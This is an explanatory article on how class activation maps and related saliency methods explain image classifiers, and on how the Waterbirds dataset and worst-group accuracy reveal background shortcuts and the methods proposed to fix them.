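# Saliency and class activation maps as explanations of image classifiers, and the Waterbirds background shortcut

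## What a saliency map claims, and three reasons it may light up the background

A saliency map is a grid of values laid over an image, with higher values where an explanation method rates the pixels as having mattered more to a classifier's output. Software usually draws it as a translucent heat map over the photograph. People use these maps because an image classifier is a long chain of arithmetic on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly off those numbers. In mammography, for instance, Jaheen (2026) notes in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* that readers take a map that lights up the lesion as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) describe the message to the user as a claim that the network used the highlighted areas for its prediction, then show cases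 where that claim is false.

Suppose a classifier trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds labels a sparrow pasted onto a picture of a lake as a waterbird, and the saliency map for that label highlights the lake but not the sparrow. Pictures like this make up part of Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by combining bird photographs with land and water backgrounds that usually match the bird. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists only 184 landbirds on water among the 4,795 training images. The classifier may have learned to recognise lakes, but the highlighted lake alone doesn't establish that, for reasons that come from how the map is computed.

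### From feature maps to a heat map

A classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $S_c$ into confidences, which are positive and add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{j}\exp(S_j)}$$

Most layers in a convolutional network slide small filters across their input. The responses of one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map. Early feature maps tend to pick out edges and textures, while late ones respond to things like heads, wheels or waves.

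A class activation map (CAM) is a weighted sum of feature maps. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and found that most differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from, and how they evaluate the result. The original version, by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, takes the weights straight from the network. It needs a network that ends in a particular way: the last convolutional layer produces feature maps $A^k$ with $Z$ cells each, the network averages each map into a single number, and one final layer multiplies these averages by class weights $w_k^c$ and adds them up. Swapping the order of the two sums gives the map:

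$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

So $M_c$ is the logit spread out over the grid, apart from a constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. But CAM only works with certain architectures. To use it on networks such as AlexNet and VGGnet, they had to remove the final layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

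Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a year later, works on ordinary convolutional networks without retraining. It replaces the weight $w_k^c$ with an average of gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the logit $y^c$ would change if one cell of one feature map changed slightly:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

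ReLU sets every negative value to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it because they wanted only the features that count in favour of the class. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to another category in the picture.

The arithmetic is easy to follow on a toy network with two feature maps of 3 by 3 cells. The first responds to ripples and the second to a short, seed-cracking beak, and the sparrow sits in the middle of the picture:

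$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\3&0&3\\3&3&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3&0\\0&6&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The averages are 2 and 1. Let the waterbird weights be 1 for ripples and −0.5 for the beak, and the landbird weights −0.5 and 1. The waterbird logit is then 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the landbird logit is −0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 0, and softmax gives 82% confidence in "waterbird". The class activation map for that answer is

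$$M_{\text{waterbird}} = A^1 - 0.5\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&1\\3&-3&3\\3&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

and its nine cells average 1.5, the logit again. Grad-CAM gives the same grid divided by nine, with −0.5 and −3 replaced by zero. The division drops out when the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, and what remains is a glowing lake around a dark sparrow.

Two properties of this small map also hold for real ones. First, it is specific to one class. The "landbird" map of the same picture peaks on the sparrow, with a value of 6. Second, the dark centre does not mean that the network ignored the sparrow. The beak lowered the waterbird logit by half a point, but ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a cell that counted against the class looks the same as one that had no effect.

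Real maps are not much finer than this one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for an input of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 or 16 pixels wide. CAM methods usually use the last convolutional layer because its feature maps relate most closely to the classes, but by that depth the network has discarded most of the spatial detail. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation. This produces the smooth outlines in published heat maps, so a glow that extends slightly past a bird's tail may mean nothing.

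Laying the grid over the photograph also assumes that each cell's position matches the part of the image it responds to. A cell in a late layer responds to a patch of the image wider than its own square, so a hot cell beside the sparrow may be responding to the sparrow. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from cells to pixels "a huge leap of trust", but defends it on the grounds that convolutional networks roughly preserve location from layer to layer.

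### Three explanations of a coloured lake

The first explanation is that the map is accurate and the classifier does use the lake. It has then learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data but relies on a spurious feature, one that goes with the label in training but is not part of what the label means. Here the spurious feature is the water. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position. It did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed. Test images sampled in the same way as the training images cannot expose such a rule, because the rule works on them too.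 The paper also gives an example from natural images, in which networks recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach.

A map can help find a rule of this kind. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 search-engine images for each, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. When they counted, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement fits what the maps suggested, though counting the images first would have led to the same fix.

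The second explanation is that the classifier does not use the lake and the map is wrong. Grad-CAM can make this error because it gives each feature map one weight for the whole grid. Suppose the later layers of the toy network use ripples only in the top row. The gradient for the ripple map is then, say, 1 in the three top cells and 0 in the other six, which averages to 1/3. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole ripple map by 1/3. Leaving the beak aside, the top row gets 1/3 and the bottom row gets 1, so the part of the lake that cannot affect the answer appears three times as bright as the part that can. The original CAM avoids this error because its networks do apply the same weight to every cell of a feature map.

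The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports Grad-CAM maps of medical scans that made a model seem to predict lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall. The paper proposes HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell before adding them up, so a cell with zero gradient stays dark. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network that has no access to the bottom strip of the image, and Grad-CAM still marked parts of that strip.

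The third explanation is that the map may come from a search for whatever makes the classifier most confident. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) also adds up weighted feature maps. To choose the weights, it multiplies the photograph by the map, which darkens low-valued regions, then runs the classifier on the darkened photograph and adjusts the weights to maximise the score for the chosen class. The final map is a confidence-optimised mask. In the toy picture, suppose that darkening the sparrow sets the beak map to zero and leaves the ripples unchanged. The waterbird logit rises to 2, the landbird logit falls to −1, and confidence in "waterbird" rises from 82% to 95%. The search will therefore keep the lake and hide the bird. The map correctly shows which parts of the picture, kept on their own, make the classifier surest of "waterbird", but not how the classifier reached 82%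 on the whole picture, sparrow included.

The two answers agree about the lake in the toy case, but they can differ in others. Sicre (2023), in *Visual interpretability*, a set of slides by one of Opti-CAM's developers, compares the per-image search to making adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Such a search can find changes that move the score for reasons unrelated to the original photograph. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) shows a mask optimised to lower, rather than raise, the score for a maypole. The mask produced artefacts in the sky instead of covering the maypole. Opti-CAM's mask has far less freedom because it can only combine existing feature maps, so the maypole example is more a warning about mask optimisation in general than evidence about Opti-CAM.

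Saliency maps are hard to interpret partly because users seldom say which question they want answered. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found no consensus in the field on what the maps are for. More than one of the explanations can also be true at once. For example, a classifier may rely on the lake a little while the map exaggerates how much.

### Faithful and plausible

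A map is faithful if it marks what the classifier used, and plausible if it marks what a person expects to matter, which is usually the object. The distinction in this form comes from work on language, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticised researchers for conflating the two. If the classifier relied on the lake, a map that highlights the lake is faithful but implausible. A map that highlights the sparrow instead would be plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg suggest may be the worst case because it reassures the user about a classifier that deserves suspicion.

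Nobody can therefore judge faithfulness by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation, so a human rating of a map can only measure plausibility. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of X-rays in which every tumour image also carries a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will rely on the cross, and a doctor shown a map that highlights the cross will call it a bad map. Metrics that check whether a map falls on the object also measure plausibility, so they would give the faithful map a low score on a dataset with a background shortcut.

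Definitions of faithfulness vary in strictness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Selvaraju and colleagues used a weaker standard, agreement with a slower method that covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean the same ordering of patches. Grad-CAM scored higher than the older methods, but its agreement with the slower method was still loose.

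### Evidence from outside the map

Any of the three explanations can make the map highlight the lake, so choosing between them takes evidence from outside the map. Some of this evidence concerns only the classifier. Accuracy measured separately for each combination of bird and background can show that a classifier relies on the background across a dataset, but not whether it did so in a particular photograph. To test that, an experimenter can replace the lake with a meadow and see whether the waterbird logit falls. However, the edited image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the logit may change for that reason.

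Jaheen's mammography study shows how much checking this takes. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. That gap could come from the images, the classifiers or the saliency method. Jaheen filled in each lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the classifier's score with the drop from filling in similar patches elsewhere. This showed that the classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts. Maps from networks with randomised weights showed no gap, so the gap came partly from what the classifiers had learned. But much of it came from the mix of cases, because dense breasts more often had calcifications, which all the methods located poorly.

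A derivation from a method's formula, like the averaging argument above, can show what the method will do on every network of a given form, but not how often the error matters in trained networks. If a network cannot use part of the image, any colour the map shows there is a mistake. Tests like these can reveal a method's errors but cannot prove it reliable, since a map that stays dark over the unused region may still be wrong elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg think the field already has too many such refutations. They argue that any explanation simplifies, so a counterexample will always turn up, and that it is more useful to know how faithful a method is on a given kind of model and input.

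Answering that question requires images for which the experimenter knows what the classifier relies on. Domeniconi and colleagues drew geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds and used the same backgrounds for every class. Their networks still reached about 99% accuracy, so a map that highlights the background is wrong. In other experiments, the experimenter adds an artificial mark that goes with one label, confirms that the classifier has come to depend on it, and counts how often the map highlights it. Results on these marks may not hold for a lake, which is large, varied and present in the photograph for ordinary reasons. Studies of people instead measure whether a user who sees the lake highlighted goes on to suspect the classifier.

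## The Waterbirds dataset and what accuracy by group reveals

Measuring accuracy for each combination of bird and background requires images with known labels for both. Sagawa and colleagues made such images by cutting birds out of photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) and pasting them onto scene photographs from the Places dataset. CUB covers 200 species and includes an outline of the bird in each photograph, which they used to cut it out. The backgrounds show either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest).

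Birds are labelled by species. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) are waterbirds, and all other species are landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. This gives four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Classifying by background alone would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%.

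In the validation and test sets, half of each type of bird is on water and half on land, so the background-only rule would be right half the time. This balance also puts enough waterbirds on land into the test set to measure accuracy on them. Since the experimenters chose the backgrounds, any large difference in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land has to come from the background. In ordinary photographs, the two groups might also differ in species, distance or lighting.

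### Why the average hides the failure

Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all examples, produced a network with 97.3% average test accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately of the four, was 60.0%.

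Both numbers can be true because of how the average weights the groups. Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy in each group of the test set, then weighted the groups by their shares of the training set:

$$\text{average} = 0.730\,a_{\text{land, land}} + 0.220\,a_{\text{water, water}} + 0.038\,a_{\text{land, water}} + 0.012\,a_{\text{water, land}}$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy in a group, with the bird named first and the background second. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, or about 1.2%. A network that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still have an average accuracy of 98.8%. If they are the group with 60.0% accuracy, their errors lower the average by about half a percentage point.

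Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and reported all four accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.5% |
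| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.9% |

These accuracies average 98.1% when weighted by each group's share of the training data. Le and colleagues averaged over the balanced test images and got 91.2%. Two papers can therefore report averages seven points apart for the same network, so an average for Waterbirds is hard to interpret unless the paper states how it was weighted.

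Comparing birds of the same type across backgrounds is a better way to measure background reliance than looking at the lowest accuracy alone. Waterbirds are the rarer label, and a network that answered "landbird" whenever in doubt would do badly on them against any background. Accuracy was 24 points lower for waterbirds and 13 points lower for landbirds on the unusual background than on the usual one. Both drops are in the direction we would expect if the network used the background as a shortcut.

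### Training for the worst group

The 1.2% weight matters during training too. The loss on an image is a number that grows as the network gives less confidence to the correct label, and ordinary training minimises its average. Sagawa and colleagues proposed minimising the loss of the worst group instead, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO):

$$\min_\theta \; \max\big\{L_1(\theta),\, L_2(\theta),\, L_3(\theta),\, L_4(\theta)\big\}$$

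Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $L_1$ to $L_4$ are the average losses on the training images of the four groups. Suppose the average loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for every other group. The quantity that ordinary training minimises is then already down to 0.07, while the quantity that group DRO minimises is 2. In practice, group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high.

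This change alone had a limited effect because ResNet-50 is large enough to fit every training image. After ordinary training, it classified 100% of the training images in all four groups correctly, so even the worst group's loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing to minimise. With the usual settings, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, it made no difference.

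Sagawa and colleagues then kept the network from fitting every training image in two ways. The first was a penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual. The network then had to make some errors, and under ordinary training these fell in the small groups, where they added least to the average loss. Worst-group test accuracy was 21.3% after ordinary training and 84.6% after group DRO. The second was to stop after one pass through the training images instead of 300, which gave worst-group accuracies of 6.7% and 86.0%, respectively. Average accuracy was similar for both methods, at 95.7% for ordinary training and 96.6% for group DRO with the penalty, and 93.8% and 93.2% with early stopping.

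These comparisons overstate group DRO's advantage because both restrictions lower ordinary training well below its original 60.0%. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each method, group DRO reached 91.4% and ordinary training 63.7%. A much simpler method, drawing training images equally often from each group, reached 88.0%, so most of the improvement on Waterbirds came from giving the rare groups more weight. On a language task, however, the simpler method scored slightly below ordinary training.

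Group DRO also needs a background label for every training image. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by training one network briefly, collecting the images it got wrong, and training a second network with those images repeated many times. The brief training is meant to teach the first network the shortcut, so its mistakes should include many of the waterbirds on land. Over four datasets, this method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. But Liu and colleagues still chose the settings using a validation set with group labels, and found these labels essential, so someone still has to suspect the background before accuracy can be measured by group.

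### Birds on plain grey

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested how much a network with 60% accuracy on its worst group has learned about birds. They put the test birds on a uniform grey background and compared networks trained on four versions of the data. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

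| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained on no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, so the background alone would have been enough to classify every training image correctly. Yet with the backgrounds removed, it still did almost as well as the network trained on plain grey backgrounds. A network that used only the background could not have done this, so "it looks only at the water" is too strong a description even here. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but it gave the background so much weight that the background often overrode them.

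Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence for this sort of vote. The logits for a complete Waterbirds image were close to the sum of the logits for the background alone and the bird alone. The toy network in the previous section also sums contributions, with the lake adding 2 to the waterbird logit and the beak subtracting 0.5.

Low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned a shortcut from its training set. The network in the last row was trained only on birds against grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned from those images that water goes with waterbirds. Yet when tested with the scenery restored, its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, barely above that of the network trained on the usual Waterbirds mix. Perhaps the unfamiliar scenery disrupted its predictions, or perhaps the network had already learned an association with water from ImageNet. The first two rows are better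 evidence of a shortcut learned from the training set, because both networks trained on birds with scenery and only the proportions differed. Raising the share of birds on matching backgrounds from 50% to 95% lowered worst-group accuracy by 18 points.

Because the bird features could have come from ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture, such as an item of clothing or a vehicle, in the bottom half. The digit was the shortcut. When it matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the networks still learned the features needed to recognize the harder picture. Those features were hard to recover only when the digit always matched the label and the other picture was much more complex, as with cars and trucks.

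If the features are there and only their weighting is wrong, changing the weighting should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues froze every layer except the last, which computes the logits as a weighted sum of the features, and refitted that layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. When Le and colleagues repeated this, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% on waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% on landbirds on water, but fell by 4.0 and 1.5 points on the two large groups. Average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5% over the balanced test images, but fell from 98.1% to 95.3% when the groups were weighted by their shares of the training set.

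Le and colleagues doubted that the refitted networks were free of shortcuts. They examined networks trained on photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Some features responded to the lesion in photographs without a patch, but to the patch in photographs that had one. Refitting the last layer kept some of these mixed features, since it can only raise or lower the weight of a whole feature. The evidence is a handful of activation maps, which Le and colleagues concede may not be accurate enough.

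A network's features can also contain background information that doesn't determine its prediction. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared networks that were trained in several ways but had similar accuracy on Waterbirds. Their internal features differed sharply, including in how easily a second classifier could predict the background from them. The paper treats background information in the features, the network's predictions and its accuracy by group as related but distinct.

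### Wrong labels, pasted birds and a single shortcut

Some Waterbirds labels are wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) confirms that the original Waterbirds script looked for "tern" anywhere in a species name, and so mislabelled Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water birds. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prints a land or water label for each CUB species in a related dataset, and gives both birds the same wrong label. The "tern" in "Eastern" would also explain why its list has Eastern Towhee as a water bird but Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird.

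Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) had already reported in *MaskTune* that some landbirds were mislabelled because of similar names and that some backgrounds were faulty. They also made a corrected version of the dataset.

Even these few errors can affect worst-group accuracy. Wang and colleagues' list has about 45 water species, so the three wrong ones are about one in fifteen. If the species are about equally common, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on "waterbirds on land", close to the best worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. A network trained on these labels can learn the errors too and score above 93%, but a difference of a point or two between good methods may have little to do with backgrounds.

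A second limit is that the birds are pasted in without regard to how they would sit in a scene, so a towhee can end up standing on open water. This artificiality makes the comparison between groups clean, but it also makes it uncertain whether the effect would be similar in size in ordinary photographs.

Waterbirds also has only one planned shortcut, while UrbanCars, a dataset of cars, has two: the background and a second object in the picture. With two shortcuts, removing a classifier's reliance on one can cause new errors. Alavi analysed this in a simple linear model, where each feature's strength is added if it supports the correct answer and subtracted if it doesn't, and the answer is right when the total is positive. If the car has strength 2, the background 3 and the second object 2, a car with a misleading background and a matching object gets a total of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the answer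 is right. If further training then removes all reliance on the object, the total drops to 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer is wrong, because the object had been offsetting the background.

Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi proved that in the linear model, removing a shortcut can never lower worst-group accuracy, though it can lower the accuracy of other groups. In the example, the worst case is a car for which both cues mislead. Removing a shortcut raises its total from −3 to −1, so the model still classifies it wrongly. Alavi's experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern of gains and losses. Waterbirds has only one shortcut, so it cannot be used to test whether a method that fixes the background shortcut has made some other cue more important.

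### Results from 2026

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reran many of these methods with ResNet-50, five times each. They used overall validation accuracy, rather than accuracy by group, to decide when to stop training. Worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with ordinary training, 82.2% with group DRO and 90.7% with last-layer retraining. The result for ordinary training is about 15 points higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first reported for the same architecture, so training details matter a good deal.

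They then removed the 240 images in which bird and background disagree. Accuracy fell to 33.4% with ordinary training, 27.6% with group DRO and 15.1% with last-layer retraining. Group DRO and last-layer retraining both work by giving more weight to images that break the pattern, and none were left. The network probably still contained the features for recognising birds, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' test, but training the last layer on this data no longer favoured them over background features.

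Roder and Schweighofer's own method creates the missing images. A small network, trained on 287 images in which a person had marked the bird, separates birds from backgrounds. A second network fills the holes left in the backgrounds, and the method then places the birds on randomly chosen backgrounds. It reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy without using any of the 240 images. The method works because Roder and Schweighofer knew the shortcut was in the background, and they warn that it does not help when the spurious feature is on the object itself.

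The study also tested three large general-purpose models that had no training on Waterbirds. CLIP, which matches images to short texts, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. SAM 3, which outlines whatever object a user names, had 38.0%. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a language model that accepts images, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background and did much worse without that instruction. So training on a large, varied image collection does not by itself solve the problem, though the comparison leaves out the strongest proprietary models of 2026.

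It also depends on the task. On a dataset of four dog breeds in generated scenes, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dogs in CLIP's training data and to the lack of a strong link between breed and scenery. Waterbirds tend to be photographed near water, so a model can learn that association in pretraining.

Wang and colleagues' dataset uses the original CUB photographs, without pasting birds onto new backgrounds. A vision-language model judged whether each background contained water. Wang and colleagues took 500 photographs for which LLaVA-v1.5, an older multimodal model, had named the wrong habitat. They corrected the model on each in turn, then tested it on other photographs of the same species. After fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights directly, accuracy was 85.2% overall and 60.9% in the worst group. After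 LiveEdit, which adjusts the model's internal activations, it was 83.8% overall and 67.7% in the worst group.

For LiveEdit the worst group was land birds on water, as one would expect. For fine-tuning it was water birds on water, the group that ought to benefit from a water shortcut. This is probably because of the photographs chosen as corrections. The original model had misclassified all of them, and 107 of the 125 with water in the background showed land birds, so fine-tuning on them could well teach the model to associate water with land birds. The worst-group score alone would not have shown which way the background was biasing the model's predictions.

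### From groups to a single photograph

If the waterbirds in Le and colleagues' two groups are alike apart from the background, at least 23 in every 100 would be labelled correctly on water and incorrectly on land. But we can't tell from the group accuracies which birds those are. When a mallard on a lake is labelled "waterbird", both the bird and the lake support that label, so the correct answer doesn't show which contributed more.

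Accuracy by group also doesn't show where in the scene the cue is. A "water background" can include waves, a shoreline, reflections and open sky, and the network may have used any of them. Finding which pixels drove one decision requires a method that works on one image at a time.

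## Masks optimised for confidence and why they can include the background

One way to find which pixels drove a decision is to hide some of them and run the classifier again. Early methods covered one patch at a time, so they missed effects that depend on several regions together. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) instead searched for a mask over the whole image. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Pixels at 1 stay as they are, while lower values blur a pixel or mix it with a constant colour or random noise.

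Let $F_c(m)$ be the network's confidence in class $c$ once mask $m$ has altered the image. Fong and Vedaldi described two searches, which they called games:

$$\text{deletion:}\;\; \min_m \Big[F_c(m)+\lambda\sum_i (1-m_i)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{preservation:}\;\; \max_m \Big[F_c(m)-\lambda\sum_i m_i\Big]$$

The aim of the deletion game is to find a small region whose removal destroys the classification, while the aim of the preservation game is to find a small region that is enough to keep it. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each pixel hidden or kept. Gradient descent took 300 steps per image, each nudging every mask value in the direction that improves the total. Fong and Vedaldi describe the aim of the preservation game as keeping the original score, but the formula also rewards any rise above it. If the network gave the whole photograph 60% confidence, a mask that raises this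 to 90% ranks above an equally large one that leaves it at 60%.

With no further restrictions, the search tends to exploit quirks of the network, as it did with the maypole. In another case, the mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network stopped recognising the picture. Fong and Vedaldi made this harder by shifting the mask at random during the search, using a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring cells. They also simplified the finished masks into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. The scores fell quickly whether they filled the hidden region with blur, noise or a constant colour. This is decent evidence that most of the masks covered regions that matter, since a mask that only exploited the network's response to one kind of blur should not work with the other fills or after being simplified.

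Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that a mask's score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so different penalty weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They fixed the area instead. For each of six areas between 5% and 80% of the image, they searched a family of smooth masks for the one with the highest class score (the logit). They then reported the smallest mask that reached the score of the whole image.

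If the search has found the true maximum, no smaller mask in the family does as well. But each area needs its own search, so the masks may not grow steadily from one area to the next. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) addresses this with a network that takes the area as an input, which makes the mask change more continuously as the area grows.

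Fong and colleagues found that the classifier gave a higher score to about 15% of one porcupine photograph than to the whole photograph.

### From Score-CAM to Opti-CAM

A free mask can take almost any shape, so it needs many restrictions. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the network's own feature maps as masks. Their method enlarges each feature map to the photograph's size, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the photograph by it and records how much the class score rises above the score for a baseline image. The softmax function turns these rises into weights, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps. They replaced Grad-CAM's gradients because a gradient only measures the effect of a tiny change. In one of their examples, the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when used as a mask.

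When half of each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs was hidden according to the map, the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 31.5% for Score-CAM, 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 63.5% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks. The comparison favours Score-CAM, which gets its weights from the same kind of masking. Score-CAM is still in use, and *Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines it with Grad-CAM and uses both as baselines.

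Score-CAM tests each feature map alone, though, and two maps that do little separately may raise the score a lot together. Opti-CAM, by Zhang and colleagues, searches over the combinations. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the photograph $x$ and store the feature maps $A^1,\dots,A^K$ of one layer.
2. Give each feature map an adjustable number $u_k$, and turn these numbers into weights with softmax, so that the weights are positive and add up to one.
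3. Add up the weighted feature maps to get a map $S(u)$.
4. Enlarge $S(u)$ to the size of the photograph and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
5. Multiply the photograph by the result, pixel by pixel, and run the network on the darkened photograph.
6. Adjust the numbers $u_k$ slightly in the direction that raises the logit of the chosen class, and repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with "up" for enlarging, $n$ for rescaling and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the search is for

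$$u^* = \arg\max_u \; f_c\big(x \odot n(\mathrm{up}(S(u)))\big), \qquad S(u)=\sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u)_k\,A^k$$

and the saliency map is $S(u^*)$. The network itself never changes, and the feature maps always come from the original photograph. Since the weights are positive, Opti-CAM can leave a feature map out but cannot subtract it, as Grad-CAM does with evidence against a class.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last column shows how often the brightest point of the map lies inside the box that annotators drew around the object.

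| Method | Average loss of confidence | Images where confidence rises | Brightest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 12.2% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| Score-CAM | 8.6% | 56.7% | 68.7% |
| Extremal perturbations (2019) | 38.1% | 22.5% | 64.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5% | 92.8% | 59.4% |

Opti-CAM has the best scores in the two confidence columns by a wide margin, and also the best Average Gain, a related score that Zhang and colleagues introduced. But these scores measure almost exactly what the method maximises, as Sicre acknowledges in his slides. High scores therefore show that the search works, but are much weaker evidence that the map explains the original decision.

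Opti-CAM came last of the four on insertion and deletion, which gradually restore or remove pixels in the order the map ranks them. Sicre objects that these tests use images unlike the training data and give sparse maps better scores. A photograph multiplied by a saliency map is also unlike the training data.

Opti-CAM is practical to run. *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) reports that it takes about 16 seconds per image on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On the same network, Grad-CAM took 0.14 seconds, Score-CAM 24 seconds and extremal perturbations 134 seconds.

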